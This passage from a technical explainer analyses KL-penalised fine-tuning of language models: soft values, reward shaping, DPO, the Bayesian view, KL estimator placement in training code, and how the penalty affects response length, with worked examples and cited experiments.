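The soft value differs from the average reward that an ordinary value predictor estimates. *Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) describes it as approaching the reference model's mean reward when β is large and the highest available reward when β approaches zero. Suppose one token leads to a certain reward of 1, and another leads to 0 or 2 with equal probability under the reference model. Both have an average reward of 1, but at β = 1 the second token has a soft value of 1.43, because the policy can later make the reward of 2 more likely while incurring a moderate KL penalty.

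A training method that tilts each token's probability according to average reward would treat these two tokens alike. Zhang (2026) notes in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* that multiplying such token-level targets together generally doesn't give the tilted distribution over responses, whereas multiplying targets based on optimal soft values does.

One can also calculate V backwards from the end of the text, averaging exp(V/β) over the next token at each prefix. The formula in terms of whole continuations requires deterministic transitions, as *Q♯* (2025), a paper on learning these values, states. Ordinary text generation meets this requirement, but a model calling a search engine whose results vary at random does not. Tilting the whole transcript would then also tilt the probabilities of the search results, which the policy can't control, so the optimal policy has to average over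 those results before choosing its tokens.

### Shaping under a KL penalty

Potential-based shaping that meets the end-state condition still leaves the optimal policy unchanged when the task already has a KL penalty. The shaping adds the same constant to every response's total reward. This multiplies every term in the tilted distribution by the same factor, and dividing by Z cancels it.

*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues, 2022) proves the result for general tasks with discounting and any reference policy. Shaping lowers the soft value of each state by its potential and leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The paper also shows that, conversely, every change to the reward that preserves the optimal policy must have this form.

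Under a KL penalty, every difference in reward between two responses affects the optimal policy, even when neither response is the best. Without the penalty, many reward changes make no difference to the optimum in a particular task. For example, raising the reward of "Green tea" from 1.5 to 1.8 leaves "Green juice" as the best response, so the unpenalised optimum doesn't change. With the penalty at β = 1, however, the same change raises the optimal probability of "Green tea" from 36% to 43%.

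### Exchanging the reference model for a reward

Adamczyk and colleagues also show that a developer can replace one reference model with another and compensate exactly through the reward. Let π_0 be the old reference model and π_1 the new one. Then

R − β log(π/π_0) = [ R + β log(π_0/π_1) ] − β log(π/π_1)

The left side is the penalised reward with the old reference model. The right side uses the new reference model and adds β times the log-ratio of the two reference models to R. They are equal for every policy and every response, so the objectives are identical, not just their optima.

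If the new reference model gives each drink a probability of one third, the adjusted rewards at β = 1 are 1.59 for "Water", 1.39 for "Green tea" and 0.80 for "Green juice", which reverses their original order. Tilting the uniform distribution by these rewards gives 0.439, 0.362 and 0.199 again. With a uniform reference, this is the previous section's split into an ordinary reward and an entropy bonus. The order reverses because, at this β, the original reference model's higher probability for water outweighs the higher task reward for juice.

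Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, also take the reward from the reference model, setting R to log π_ref(y). The tilted distribution is then the reference distribution raised to the power 1 + 1/β and rescaled. At β = 1 this means squaring the probabilities and rescaling them, so "Water" goes from 60% to 78% and "Green juice" from 10% to 2%. The optimum is a sharper version of the reference model, with no information from outside it. Tomihari and Sato also prove that raising each next-token probability to the same power generally gives a different result, because the correct next-token probabilities depend on how the possible continuations are distributed.

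Repeatedly replacing the reference model with the newly trained policy weakens the KL penalty, even though β never changes. Suppose a developer trains to the optimum, makes the result the new reference model, and trains to the optimum again with the same reward and β. The final policy is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(2R(y)/β), where π_ref is the original reference model. Training once with half the β would give the same policy.

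### The log-ratio as a shaped reward

The token-level formula can also be read backwards, from a policy to a reward. Let r be the task reward at a token, so that r is zero until the last token and R there, and set V to zero once the response has received its reward. Rafailov and colleagues write the optimum as

β log [ π\*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) ] = r(s, a) + V(after) − V(before)

The right side is the task reward plus potential-based shaping that uses the soft value as the potential and meets the end-state condition. So β times the optimal log-ratio is a shaped version of the task reward, with a value at every token instead of only at the last. Over a whole response, these values sum to R minus the soft value of the prompt. In the drinks example, the values are 0.338 for "Green" and 0.350 for "juice", which sum to 0.688, or 2 − 1.312.

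Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method introduced in 2023, relies on this relation to train on human comparisons without a separate reward model or a reinforcement-learning stage. It assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer response y to response z is σ(R(y) − R(z)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ). Replacing each reward by β times the response's log-ratio plus β log Z makes the Z terms cancel, because both responses answer the same prompt. The loss for a pair in which people chose y over z is then

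−log σ( β log [π(y)/π_ref(y)] − β log [π(z)/π_ref(z)] )

Minimising the DPO loss fits a reward to the comparisons, and the trained policy is already the tilted distribution for that reward. DPO training does not subtract a KL penalty, but β and the reference model still determine which policy fits a given set of preferences.

Rafailov and colleagues tested whether the per-token values were meaningful by training a 2.8-billion-parameter model on summaries of Reddit posts. They altered a summary of a post about a job offer, changing the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the position from entry-level to management. The implicit rewards distinguished the erroneous tokens and changed little elsewhere. The researchers examined this example by hand, so it shows that useful token-level values can emerge from comparisons of whole responses, but not how often they do.

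The implicit reward averages −β · KL(π_ref‖π) over the reference model's responses, so this average falls below zero as soon as the policy changes. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses before running DPO. The probability of those responses then tends to fall during DPO training, even while the gap between preferred and rejected responses grows. Rafailov and colleagues use the formula for the average to explain this fall.

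Being able to describe a model as optimal for an implicit reward is no evidence that it has learned the reward its developers intended. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that, under an entropy bonus, any policy with no zero probabilities is optimal if the reward is the logarithm of the policy itself. With a KL penalty, the corresponding reward for any such policy π is R = β log(π/π_ref), which makes the tilted distribution equal to π.

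### The optimum as a Bayesian update

The tilted distribution has the form of Bayes's theorem, in which the posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the reference model as the prior, exp(R/β) as the likelihood and π\* as the posterior. Maximising the penalised score is the same as minimising KL(π‖π\*), so training is a form of variational inference, which fits a manageable distribution to a posterior that is hard to compute.

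We can sample exactly from the tilted distribution π\* by drawing responses from the reference model and keeping each with probability exp((R − R_max)/β), where R_max is the highest possible reward. Subtracting R_max keeps this probability at or below 1 and doesn't affect π\*. In the drinks example at β = 1, the procedure keeps "Water" 37% of the time, "Green tea" 61% of the time and "Green juice" always, so it keeps about half of all draws. At β = 0.1, it keeps about one draw in ten.

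In the Bayesian reading, the penalty makes the target of training a distribution that keeps the reference model's variety. Korbak and colleagues argue that plain reward maximisation is the wrong objective, because even with a perfect reward and perfect exploration it favours a policy that produces only the highest-scoring text. Their reading also separates the choice of target from the method of reaching it. Fine-tuning and filtering samples can aim at the same π\*, and a developer can ask whether a bad result came from a bad reward or from a poor approximation to the target.

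Whether variety is worth keeping depends on the task. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that one might want only the best output for translation or summarisation, but they still see benefits in a full distribution, such as measuring uncertainty. Dymetman notes that some recent work on reasoning models drops the penalty as too conservative.

The mathematics does not make the reward a real likelihood. If R is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive and β = 1, then π\* is exactly the reference model conditioned on inoffensiveness. But a reward model fitted to human comparisons estimates how strongly people prefer one response to another, which is a different quantity. Bayes's theorem also has no free parameter β. Developers choose β for practical reasons, and setting it to 0.1 amounts to counting the same evidence ten times.

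The update also changes the probabilities of texts, not of facts about the world. If raters reward confident errors, the posterior gives those errors more probability than the prior did, even when the update is calculated correctly. Calling the update "Bayesian" therefore doesn't mean that the tuned model's statements are more accurate or its confidence better justified.

Korbak and colleagues say that their account offers little guidance on choosing settings such as β. They also say it had not yet explained why, in earlier RLHF experiments, the mean reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL to the reference. The tilted distribution explains part of this. If rewards on the reference model's samples follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, tilting raises the mean reward by σ²/β at a KL of σ²/(2β²), so the gain is σ · √(2·KL) at every β. But this formula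 compares the optimal policies for different values of β, whereas the experiments followed the policy through training, when it need not be optimal for any β.

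## Does training code optimise the intended objective?

Some training code optimises the intended objective, but the version that GRPO made popular does not. This depends on how the code estimates the KL and whether it puts that estimate in the reward or in the loss. Subtracting the log-ratio from the reward follows the intended objective on average, if γ = 1 and the samples come from the current policy. Other combinations pull the policy towards a different optimum or don't restrain it at all.

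### The two parts of the gradient

Training changes a model's parameters in small steps along a gradient, written ∇, which is the direction in which a quantity changes fastest. The KL to the reference is an average over the policy's own responses:

KL = Σ_y π(y) · k(y), where k(y) = log [ π(y) / π_ref(y) ]

The parameters affect both factors, so the product rule gives two terms. Since ∇π = π · ∇log π, we can write them as

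∇KL = E[ ∇k(y) ] + E[ k(y) · ∇log π(y) ]

where E is the average over responses sampled from the policy. The first term measures how the charge on a given text changes while the choice of text stays the same. The second measures how the policy's choice of text changes.

Standard software can't differentiate through token sampling, so putting k in the loss gives only the first term. Subtracting k from the reward gives only the second term, because the algorithm treats k as a fixed number and multiplies it by ∇log π. In *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, Tang and Munos (2025) found that several open-source projects and papers differentiate a KL estimate in the loss, and showed that this generally gives the wrong gradient.

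For the log-ratio, the first term is zero. The reference model is frozen, so ∇k = ∇log π, whose average is Σ_y ∇π(y). This sum is the gradient of the total probability, which is always one, so it is zero. The second term is then the whole gradient, so putting the log-ratio in the reward is correct, while putting it in the loss adds only noise that averages to zero.

### Three formulas and two placements

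Nobody can sum over every possible response, so code estimates the KL from sampled tokens. Three formulas are common, all of which John Schulman described in a blog post. If ℓ is the log-ratio of the sampled token, they are

K1 = ℓ

K2 = ℓ²/2

K3 = ℓ + e^(−ℓ) − 1

Ziegler and colleagues use K1 in the reward as a per-token penalty, while the original version of GRPO uses K3 in the loss. K3 is K1 plus the term e^(−ℓ) − 1, which equals π_ref/π − 1. This term averages to zero under the policy, so K3 has the same average as K1. K3 is also never negative, and it usually varies less than K1 from sample to sample when the policy and the reference model are close.

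The yes-or-no example from the first section shows that a good estimate of the KL does not guarantee a good estimate of its gradient. The policy gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and the reference model gives it 0.2. The last two columns show the average rate at which the penalty appears to rise as the policy moves probability from "No" to "Yes". The correct rate is 1.79.

| Formula | Value for "Yes" | Value for "No" | Average | Slope in the loss | Slope in the reward |
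|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | 1.10 | −0.69 | 0.38 | 0 | 1.79 |
| K2 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 1.79 | 0.36 |
| K3 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 1.67 | 0.13 |

K2 overestimates the KL here, but using it in the loss gives the correct gradient, because differentiating ℓ²/2 gives ℓ · ∇log π. Tang and Munos derived this result, and *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) matches their gradients for all three formulas at a fixed prefix.

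K3 estimates the KL correctly, but it doesn't give the correct slope, 1.79, in either the loss or the reward. In the loss, its slope is 1.67, which is the slope of the KL in the other direction, KL(reference‖policy). In the reward, its slope is the difference, 1.79 − 1.67 = 0.12, which barely restrains the policy. Once the policy's probability of "Yes" passes about 0.66, K3 in the reward penalises "No" so much more than "Yes" that the slope becomes negative, which pushes the policy further from the reference model. At 0.9, the slope is −4.2.

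When K3 is used in the loss, it restrains the policy only through the term added to reduce noise. Tang and Munos point out that multiplying this term by any constant leaves the average of K3 unchanged but multiplies its expected gradient by that constant. With a constant of 2, the same β would restrain the policy twice as strongly. With a constant of 0, the formula becomes K1, whose expected gradient in the loss is zero.

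### The optimum under K3 in the loss

For a single choice, K3 in the loss maximises the reward minus β · KL(π_ref‖π). Adding probability to response y changes this score at the rate R(y) + β · π_ref(y)/π(y). At the optimum, the rate must equal the same constant, λ, for every response, which gives

π(y) = β · π_ref(y) / (λ − R(y))

where λ is whatever value makes the probabilities sum to one. It is always above the highest reward.

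This optimum also keeps responses of equal reward in their reference proportions, but it suppresses low-reward responses much less than the tilted distribution does. When β is small, a response whose reward is below the best keeps a fraction of its reference probability close to β divided by the reward gap, whereas the tilted distribution cuts it exponentially. In the drinks example, the two optima are similar at β = 1, with "Water" at 43% under the K3 loss and 44% under the tilted distribution. At β = 0.1, "Water" gets 5.9% under the K3 loss and 0.03% under the tilted distribution, while "Green juice" gets 88% and 98% respectively.

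Tang and Munos confirmed the difference on problems with 100 possible responses. Policies trained with the K3 loss approached the optimum above but did not reach the tilted distribution. When they tried to minimise the KL without a reward, using K1 in the loss, the policy drifted and the KL rose during training.

Tang and Munos use "reverse KL" in the opposite sense to most papers. When they write that the K3 estimate "incidentally minimizes reverse-KL divergence", they mean the KL from the reference. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) follows their usage.

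*Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the K3 loss as a first-order approximation to the correct loss. The correct gradient multiplies ∇log π by ℓ = log(π/π_ref), while the K3 loss multiplies it by 1 − π_ref/π. The two multipliers are close when the policy and the reference model give similar probabilities. If the policy makes a response 100 times as probable as the reference model does, the correct multiplier is 4.6, but the K3 loss gives 0.99. If the policy makes it 100 times less probable, the multipliers are −4.6 and −99. The K3 loss therefore applies too weak a penalty to responses that the policy has made much more probable, and it can produce huge updates when the policy samples a response that it has made much less probable.

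Whether this is a mistake depends on what the developer wanted. Tang and Munos call it a bug. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) instead places K3 in a family of "unnormalised" KL divergences that a designer can choose from. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Policy Gradient*, make the choice explicit, with a K2 loss for the KL to the reference and a K3 loss for the KL from it. Using K3 in the loss is a problem when the code is documented as using the KL to the reference, because the results about the tilted distribution then don't apply.

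### Charges on later tokens

So far, the response has been a single choice. With many tokens, there is a second error, which affects even a K2 loss. An early token changes the prefixes that the policy goes on to visit, and so changes the charges on later tokens. For a response of T tokens, the full gradient of the KL is

∇KL = E[ Σ_t (ℓ_t + ℓ_(t+1) + … + ℓ_T) · ∇log π(a_t | s_t) ]

Each token's multiplier is the sum of its own log-ratio, ℓ_t, and all later ones. Earlier log-ratios drop out because the current token can't affect them. A loss computed separately at each token keeps only ℓ_t, so Tang and Munos call its gradient partial. Calculating the KL exactly over the whole vocabulary at each prefix doesn't restore the later log-ratios, because it still treats the prefix as given.

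In the response "Yes.", the log-ratios were 1.10 for "Yes", 0 for the full stop and −0.69 for the end token. The full gradient gives "Yes" a multiplier of 0.41, because the end token's negative log-ratio offsets most of the 1.10. A token-level K2 loss gives "Yes" a multiplier of 1.10. The full stop gets −0.69 under the full gradient and 0 under the token-level loss. Only the end token gets the same multiplier from both.

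With K1 in the reward, each token's update accounts for the KL penalties on later tokens, because reinforcement learning credits each token with the rewards that follow it. Liu and colleagues proved that K2 in the loss has the same gradient as K1 in the reward, but their proof treats the entire response as one action. The equivalence fails if the code applies K2 to each token. Training then converges to a policy that reweights each token's reference probability according to the average reward that follows, but ignores the later KL penalties. This omission matters most for early tokens because they have the most text after them.

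With K3, a token-level loss is even harder to interpret. The true KL from the reference averages over prefixes that the reference model writes, but the training code uses prefixes that the policy writes. Tang and Munos conclude that the result isn't part of the gradient of any standard divergence between whole responses. The formula with λ therefore applies only to a single choice, not to complete responses.

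The same issue arises in distillation, where a model (the student) learns to imitate a teacher, which plays the role of the reference model. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) reports that most distillation papers use an objective that ignores how the sampled text depends on the student. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026) proves that the gradient of the full objective, which includes this dependence, acts like that of a token-level objective with an altered teacher. The altered teacher favours tokens after which the original teacher and the student agree more closely.

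Tang and Munos tested the effect by distilling a 70-billion-parameter Llama model into an 8-billion-parameter one. The token-level K3 loss did little to reduce the KL to the teacher. A token-level loss with the correct gradient for each token's own KL did reduce it, and including the KL penalties on later tokens reduced it faster. This is a demanding test because the two models start far apart and the KL is the only objective.

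The evidence from reward training is less consistent. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) added the missing KL penalties from later tokens to GRPO and trained three Qwen3 models on mathematics. On the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the 30-billion-parameter model solved 45% of problems in at least one of 16 attempts with the added penalties, and 22% with the usual KL loss. The 4-billion-parameter model solved 42% with the added penalties and 51% with the usual loss. The correction makes the gradient match the stated objective, but a policy closer to that objective's optimum won't necessarily solve more problems.

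### Tests of the four combinations

The most direct comparison comes from Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a set of competition problems, and rewarded correct final answers. They tried K1 and K3 in the reward and in the loss, with β at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. They used only fresh samples and the RLOO algorithm, which compared each response's reward with the average reward of the other four responses to the same prompt.

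| Combination | Expected effect of the penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | KL to the reference | stable |
| K1 in the loss | none, only noise | unstable in several runs |
| K3 in the reward | KL to the reference minus token-level KL from the reference | partial or complete collapse at every β |
| K3 in the loss | token-level KL from the reference | stable |

With K1 in the loss, Llama was unstable at every β except 0.1. Qwen was stable at β = 0.05, performing much as it did without a penalty, and unstable at β = 1. The paper gives conflicting accounts of the Qwen run at β = 0.1. Shah and colleagues suggest that the noise destabilised training, which would explain how a term with no average effect could do harm. They attribute the collapse with K3 in the reward to that combination's high bias and variance. The reversed slope in the yes-or-no example shows one way such a bias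 could make training diverge.

Liu and colleagues found that K1 in the loss did no harm when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO at β = 0.5. The training curves were nearly indistinguishable from those of a run without a KL term. Both findings are consistent with a K1 gradient that averages to zero, because the harm from its noise can depend on the model, the batch size and β. Neither study found that K1 in the loss restrained the policy. In the same setting, Liu and colleagues found that K2 in the loss kept the policy closer to the reference model than K3 did, with less variation in rewards and response lengths.

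Shah and colleagues also compared the two stable combinations on two sets of mathematics problems and on college physics, chemistry and biology questions, which were outside the training domain. At β = 0.05, Qwen scored an average of 6.21% higher on mathematics and 19.06% higher on science with K1 in the reward than with K3 in the loss. For Llama, the gains were 15.94% and 3.65% respectively. These are relative improvements, so a rise from 50% to 53.1% accuracy would count as 6.2%.

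Two different penalties may not restrain a policy equally at the same β. Lower values of β gave higher scores with both combinations, so K1 in the reward might have scored higher partly because it restrained the policy less. An experiment by Tang and Munos makes this more plausible. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH, but at the much lower β of 0.001. When they compared training reward at equal KL, the correct gradient and the K3 loss performed about equally well. They think this is because the two directions of KL nearly coincide when the policy stays close to the reference model.

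Another experiment by Shah and colleagues also supports the gradient explanation. On fresh samples, putting the same estimator in both the reward and the loss supplies both terms of ∇KL, so even K3 gives the correct gradient. At β = 0.1, Qwen scored higher with either K1 or K3 in both places than with K3 only in the loss. K1 only in the reward also outscored K3 only in the loss. On the science questions, K3 in both places scored best. These runs lasted only 150 steps and used one model, so it's unclear how much of the advantage would persist in longer training.

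### Normalised rewards

Putting K1 in the reward is correct only if the algorithm doesn't then transform the reward in a way that changes the objective. RLOO subtracts an average, which leaves the objective unchanged, but GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which changes it. Yao and colleagues show that, with rewards of 0 and 1 and a large group, GRPO maximises 2 · arcsin(√p) for each prompt, where p is the probability of a correct answer. The slope of this function is 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 at p = 0.5 and about 10 at p = 0.01 or p = 0.99.

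Even an exact KL penalty added separately would therefore vary in strength from prompt to prompt. Deriving the tilted distribution again with this objective gives the same form, but with β replaced by β · √(p(1 − p)), where p is the success rate at the optimum. At a success rate of 99%, the effective β is about a tenth of the value the developer set.

Subtracting the KL penalty from the reward before GRPO divides by the standard deviation causes a bigger problem. If all the responses to a prompt are correct, ordinary GRPO learns nothing from them, because their rewards are equal. With KL in the reward, the rewards differ only in their penalties, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels β. Making β a thousand times smaller would leave the penalty on that prompt just as strong. GRPO also gives every token in a response the same score, so the penalty no longer depends on which token departed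 from the reference model.

All three Qwen3 models that Yao and colleagues trained in this way collapsed. This is consistent with the stable runs of Shah and colleagues, because RLOO doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Yao and colleagues avoid the problem by calculating GRPO's score from the task reward alone and then subtracting, for each token, β times the sum of that token's log-ratio and all later ones.

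### Discounting and value estimates

A discount factor γ below 1 strengthens the KL penalty relative to the task reward. The general objective in *Advantage Matching* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) multiplies both the reward and the KL penalty at step t by γ^t. The task reward arrives on the last token, so it is discounted the most. Relative to that reward, the penalty for a departure from the reference model n tokens before the end is γ^(−n) times as large as it would be without discounting.

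At γ = 0.99, a departure 100 tokens before the end is penalised 2.7 times as heavily as one at the end, and a departure 500 tokens before the end about 150 times as heavily. At γ = 0.999, the factor reaches 2.7 at 1,000 tokens before the end. Discounting in effect sets a separate β for each position, highest at the start, which the developer can avoid by setting γ = 1.

PPO can produce a similar distortion even at γ = 1. It commonly uses generalised advantage estimation, which combines observed rewards with the value predictor's estimates and gives less weight to later prediction errors. With a decay factor of 0.95, an error 100 tokens later has a weight of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. This causes no distortion if the predictor is accurate, because its estimates already reflect the final reward. But if the predictor is uninformative, as it may be early in training, the decay factor acts like a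 discount factor, and a token's advantage estimate includes its own KL penalty in full but hardly any of the task reward.

The predictor also has to estimate future KL penalties, which change whenever the policy changes. Do and colleagues note that a separately trained predictor doesn't adjust automatically, so it biases the estimates used to update the policy. They avoid this bias by treating each response as a single action and comparing several complete responses to the same prompt, but this method doesn't estimate each token's value separately.

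### Samples from an older policy

Many systems make several updates from one batch of responses, or keep training while other machines generate new ones. The samples then come from an older policy, π_old. The usual correction multiplies each sampled term by the importance ratio π/π_old, which gives more weight to text that has become more probable since sampling.

PPO applies this ratio to the whole reward signal, so it also corrects a KL penalty placed in the reward. According to Liu and colleagues, code that puts the KL in the loss usually omits the correction. Even in the reward, the correction is only approximate. An exact correction would multiply the ratios of all the tokens in a response, but that product is extremely noisy for long responses, so practical code uses a separate ratio for each token. Shah and colleagues therefore regard all four of their combinations as biased on old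 samples.

K1 in the loss is useless when the samples are fresh, but it becomes harmful when they come from an older policy, π_old. Minimising the average of log π over text from π_old lowers the probability of that text, which is the same as increasing KL(π_old‖π). Each update therefore pushes the policy away from π_old, regardless of the probabilities the reference model assigns. Something similar may have happened in *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective*, which trained a language model that generates text by diffusion instead of left to right. With K1, the model improved at first and then collapsed while the estimated KL fell below zero. Training stayed smooth when K2 was used instead.

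Shah and colleagues tested the effect of training on old samples, using Qwen3-4B on an arithmetic puzzle, Countdown, with three degrees of delay and β = 0.005. Training was unstable with no penalty, with K1 in the loss, or with K3 in the reward, but stable with K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss. A penalty with the wrong gradient can therefore still stabilise training, even though it doesn't lead to the intended optimum. In a similar experiment with Qwen2.5-7B on MATH, K1 in the reward again scored higher than K3 in the loss on every evaluation.

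The developers of DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model, kept K3 in the loss but multiplied it by the importance ratio. *Read on DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) explains that they wanted to prevent the unbounded gradients that K3 produces when the policy gives a token far less probability than the reference model does. Even on fresh samples, where the ratio equals 1, its gradient is ∇log π, so differentiating the product adds the term missing from K3's own gradient. In the yes-or-no example, the multiplier for "Yes" becomes 0.43 + 0.67 = 1.10, the correct value, and the multiplier for "No" becomes 0.31 − 1 = −0.69. This corrects the gradient at each token, but Yao and colleagues point out that importance weighting does not restore the penalties on later tokens.

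Training can also target the tilted distribution π\* directly. *f-Trajectory Balance* (Fawkes and Hartford, 2026) describes a loss equal to half the squared difference between log π(y) and log π\*(y), where y is a whole response. On fresh samples, its gradient is that of KL(π‖π\*), so it follows the penalised objective exactly. On samples from an older policy, the gradient differs, but the minimum is still π\*, provided that the older policy could have written every response. The code needs log Z, which it can estimate by averaging R/β minus the log-ratio over several responses to the same prompt. If the network can't represent π\* exactly, training on old samples may still produce a different policy from training on fresh ones, because the older policy determines which errors count most.

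## Does the penalty make responses shorter or longer?

The KL penalty pulls response lengths towards those of the reference model, but this pull is weak against the reward, which mainly determines whether training makes responses longer or shorter. People often say that the penalty favours short responses, which is true of a policy that departs from the reference model by a steady amount at every token, because the penalty then grows with length. It is not true of the optimal policy.

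### Length at the optimum

To find how often the optimal policy writes a response of length L, add up the tilted distribution over all responses of that length. This gives

P\*(L) = P_ref(L) · E[ exp(R/β) | L ] / Z

where P_ref(L) is the probability that the reference model writes a response of length L, and the average is over its responses of that length. If the average is the same at every length, it cancels with Z, and the optimal policy has exactly the reference model's length distribution at any β.

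At the optimum, responses to the same prompt with equal rewards incur equal total penalties, whatever their lengths. A longer response has more log-ratios to add up, but they are zero for tokens that don't affect the reward, and the positive and negative ones partly cancel.

A reward can affect length even if its average is the same at every length, because the formula averages exp(R/β), not R. Suppose the reference model writes 100 tokens half the time and 200 tokens the other half, and rewards at both lengths are normally distributed with the same mean. If the standard deviation is 0.10 for the shorter responses and 0.15 for the longer ones, then at β = 0.1 the optimal policy writes the longer ones 65% of the time. This is because the longer responses get very high rewards more often, and the exponential gives extra weight to those rewards.

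In RLVR with a small β, the optimum is close to the filtered model, so its responses are nearly the same length as the reference model's correct answers to the same prompt. These may well be shorter than the reference model's average response. In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) sampled 4,000 answers to MATH500, a set of competition problems, from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. The 3,314 correct answers averaged 3,518 tokens and the 686 incorrect ones averaged 11,519. Some of this gap must come from harder problems, which lead to longer and less accurate answers. If correct answers are also shorter than incorrect ones to the same problem, the penalised optimum for this model produces shorter responses than the model does now.

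### When longer responses do cost more

If training has changed the policy so that each token adds k nats of KL divergence on average, the total penalty on a response of L tokens is βkL. The penalty then favors shorter responses, as is commonly claimed. At 0.42 nats per token, the rate implied by Ziegler and colleagues' 10-nat target, and β = 0.1, another 100 tokens would reduce the score by 4.2.

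One cause of such drift is that each update to the neural network also shifts the probabilities of tokens that don't affect the reward, and the penalty applies to those shifts too. Another cause is a reward that depends on every token.

One such reward is large only for responses that never break some rule, such as a ban on certain words. Suppose the reference model ends its response with probability 0.01 at each token, so its responses average 100 tokens, and 1% of its other tokens break the rule. A policy could obey the rule and keep the average length at 100 by making every permitted token about 1% more probable. Its KL would be 0.01 nats per token, or about 1 nat for an average response. The optimal policy instead moves the probability of the forbidden tokens to the end token. Its responses average 50 tokens, and its KL is 0.69 nats.

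The formula for P\*(L) gives the same answer. The reward has no length term, but the reference model rarely writes a long response without a violation, so the average of exp(R/β) falls as length increases.

A policy learns to reduce its total KL penalty by stopping early only if training counts the penalties on later tokens against the decision to continue. The token-level KL loss used in GRPO leaves those later penalties out. It still pulls the probability of stopping towards the reference model's, but it doesn't push a policy that is drifting from the reference to write shorter responses.

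### How much length a small reward can buy

Keep the same reference model, remove the rule, and add a reward of 0.005β for every token written. The optimal length distribution is then

P\*(L) ∝ 0.99^(L−1) · e^(0.005L)

Each extra token multiplies the probability by 0.99 · e^0.005, or 0.99496. The policy again stops with a constant probability, now 0.00504, so its responses average 198.5 tokens. Its KL to the reference is only 0.30 nats. The following table gives the optimum for other rewards.

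| Reward per token, divided by β | Probability of stopping | Mean length | KL to the reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.005 | 0.0149 | 66.9 | 0.07 |
| 0 | 0.0100 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.005 | 0.0050 | 198.5 | 0.30 |
| 0.008 | 0.0020 | 488.2 | 2.31 |
| 0.009 | 0.0010 | 952.6 | 6.31 |
| 0.01005 | 0 | no limit | no limit |

Doubling the length incurs only a small KL penalty because the policy changes only the probability of stopping. When it continues, it chooses words exactly as the reference model does. Each token before the last adds 0.005 nats, and the end token subtracts 0.69 nats because it is less probable under the policy than under the reference model.

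At β = 0.04, a reward of 0.0002 per token, or 0.02 per 100 extra tokens, is enough to double the length. At about twice that reward, 0.01005β per token, the growth of the exponential offsets the falling probability of longer responses under the reference model. Every length then has the same weight, the sum Z is infinite, and no optimal policy exists. Malladi (2024) points out in *The Hidden Infinity in Preference Learning* that the standard derivation of DPO does not address this problem. Z may be infinite unless something bounds the length or the reward falls as responses get longer. In practice, developers set a maximum length, and if the reward per token is above 0.01005β, most responses from an optimal policy would run up to that maximum.

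A reward that levels off leads to a finite length, but the penalty may still do little to restrain that length. A policy that always writes at least 1,000 tokens would need a KL divergence of about 10 nats from this reference model. The resulting penalty is 0.4 at β = 0.04 and 0.01 at β = 0.001. Real models don't stop at random, however. If the reference model almost never goes beyond 300 tokens, the penalty for a 1,000-token response is much larger.

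### Early experiments with PPO

In *A Long Way to Go*, the most detailed early study of length in RLHF, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) used PPO to train Llama models with 7 billion parameters on three kinds of preference data: human ratings of answers to general questions (WebGPT), votes on answers to technical questions (Stack), and synthetic preferences between replies in conversations (RLCD). They usually set β to 0.04. They also tried 0.12, expecting that a policy closer to the initial model would write responses closer in length to that model's, but found that larger values hindered training.

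In a separate experiment, a formula that scored only length replaced the reward model. The reward was highest at a target length of 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. The table gives mean lengths in tokens.

| Data | Before RL | Reward model, β = 0.04 | Reward model, β = 0.12 | Length reward, β = 0.04 | Length reward, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 120 | 118 | 167 |
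| Stack | 203 | 257 | 250 | 252 | 248 |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 97 | 98 | 163 |

With the reward model, tripling β shortened responses substantially only on WebGPT. On RLCD, responses became slightly longer. The effect on Stack is hard to judge because responses were capped at 256 tokens and both average lengths were close to that limit.

Even the WebGPT result may not mean that a stronger penalty makes the optimal responses shorter. At β = 0.04, the mean reward rose by 0.70 as responses grew by 130 tokens. Singhal and colleagues compared responses of similar length before and after training, and attributed only 2% of the improvement to anything other than length. Each extra token therefore added roughly 0.005 to the reward. For a model that stops at random after an average of 100 tokens, the optimal length grows without limit once each extra token adds more than 0.0004 at β = 0.04, or 0.0012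 at β = 0.12. Unless the reward levelled off or the initial model's lengths were much less spread out, both optima would have been near the maximum length. The higher β probably slowed training as a whole. It also cut the gain in reward roughly in half, and a panel of language models preferred the resulting responses to those of the standard run only 45% of the time.

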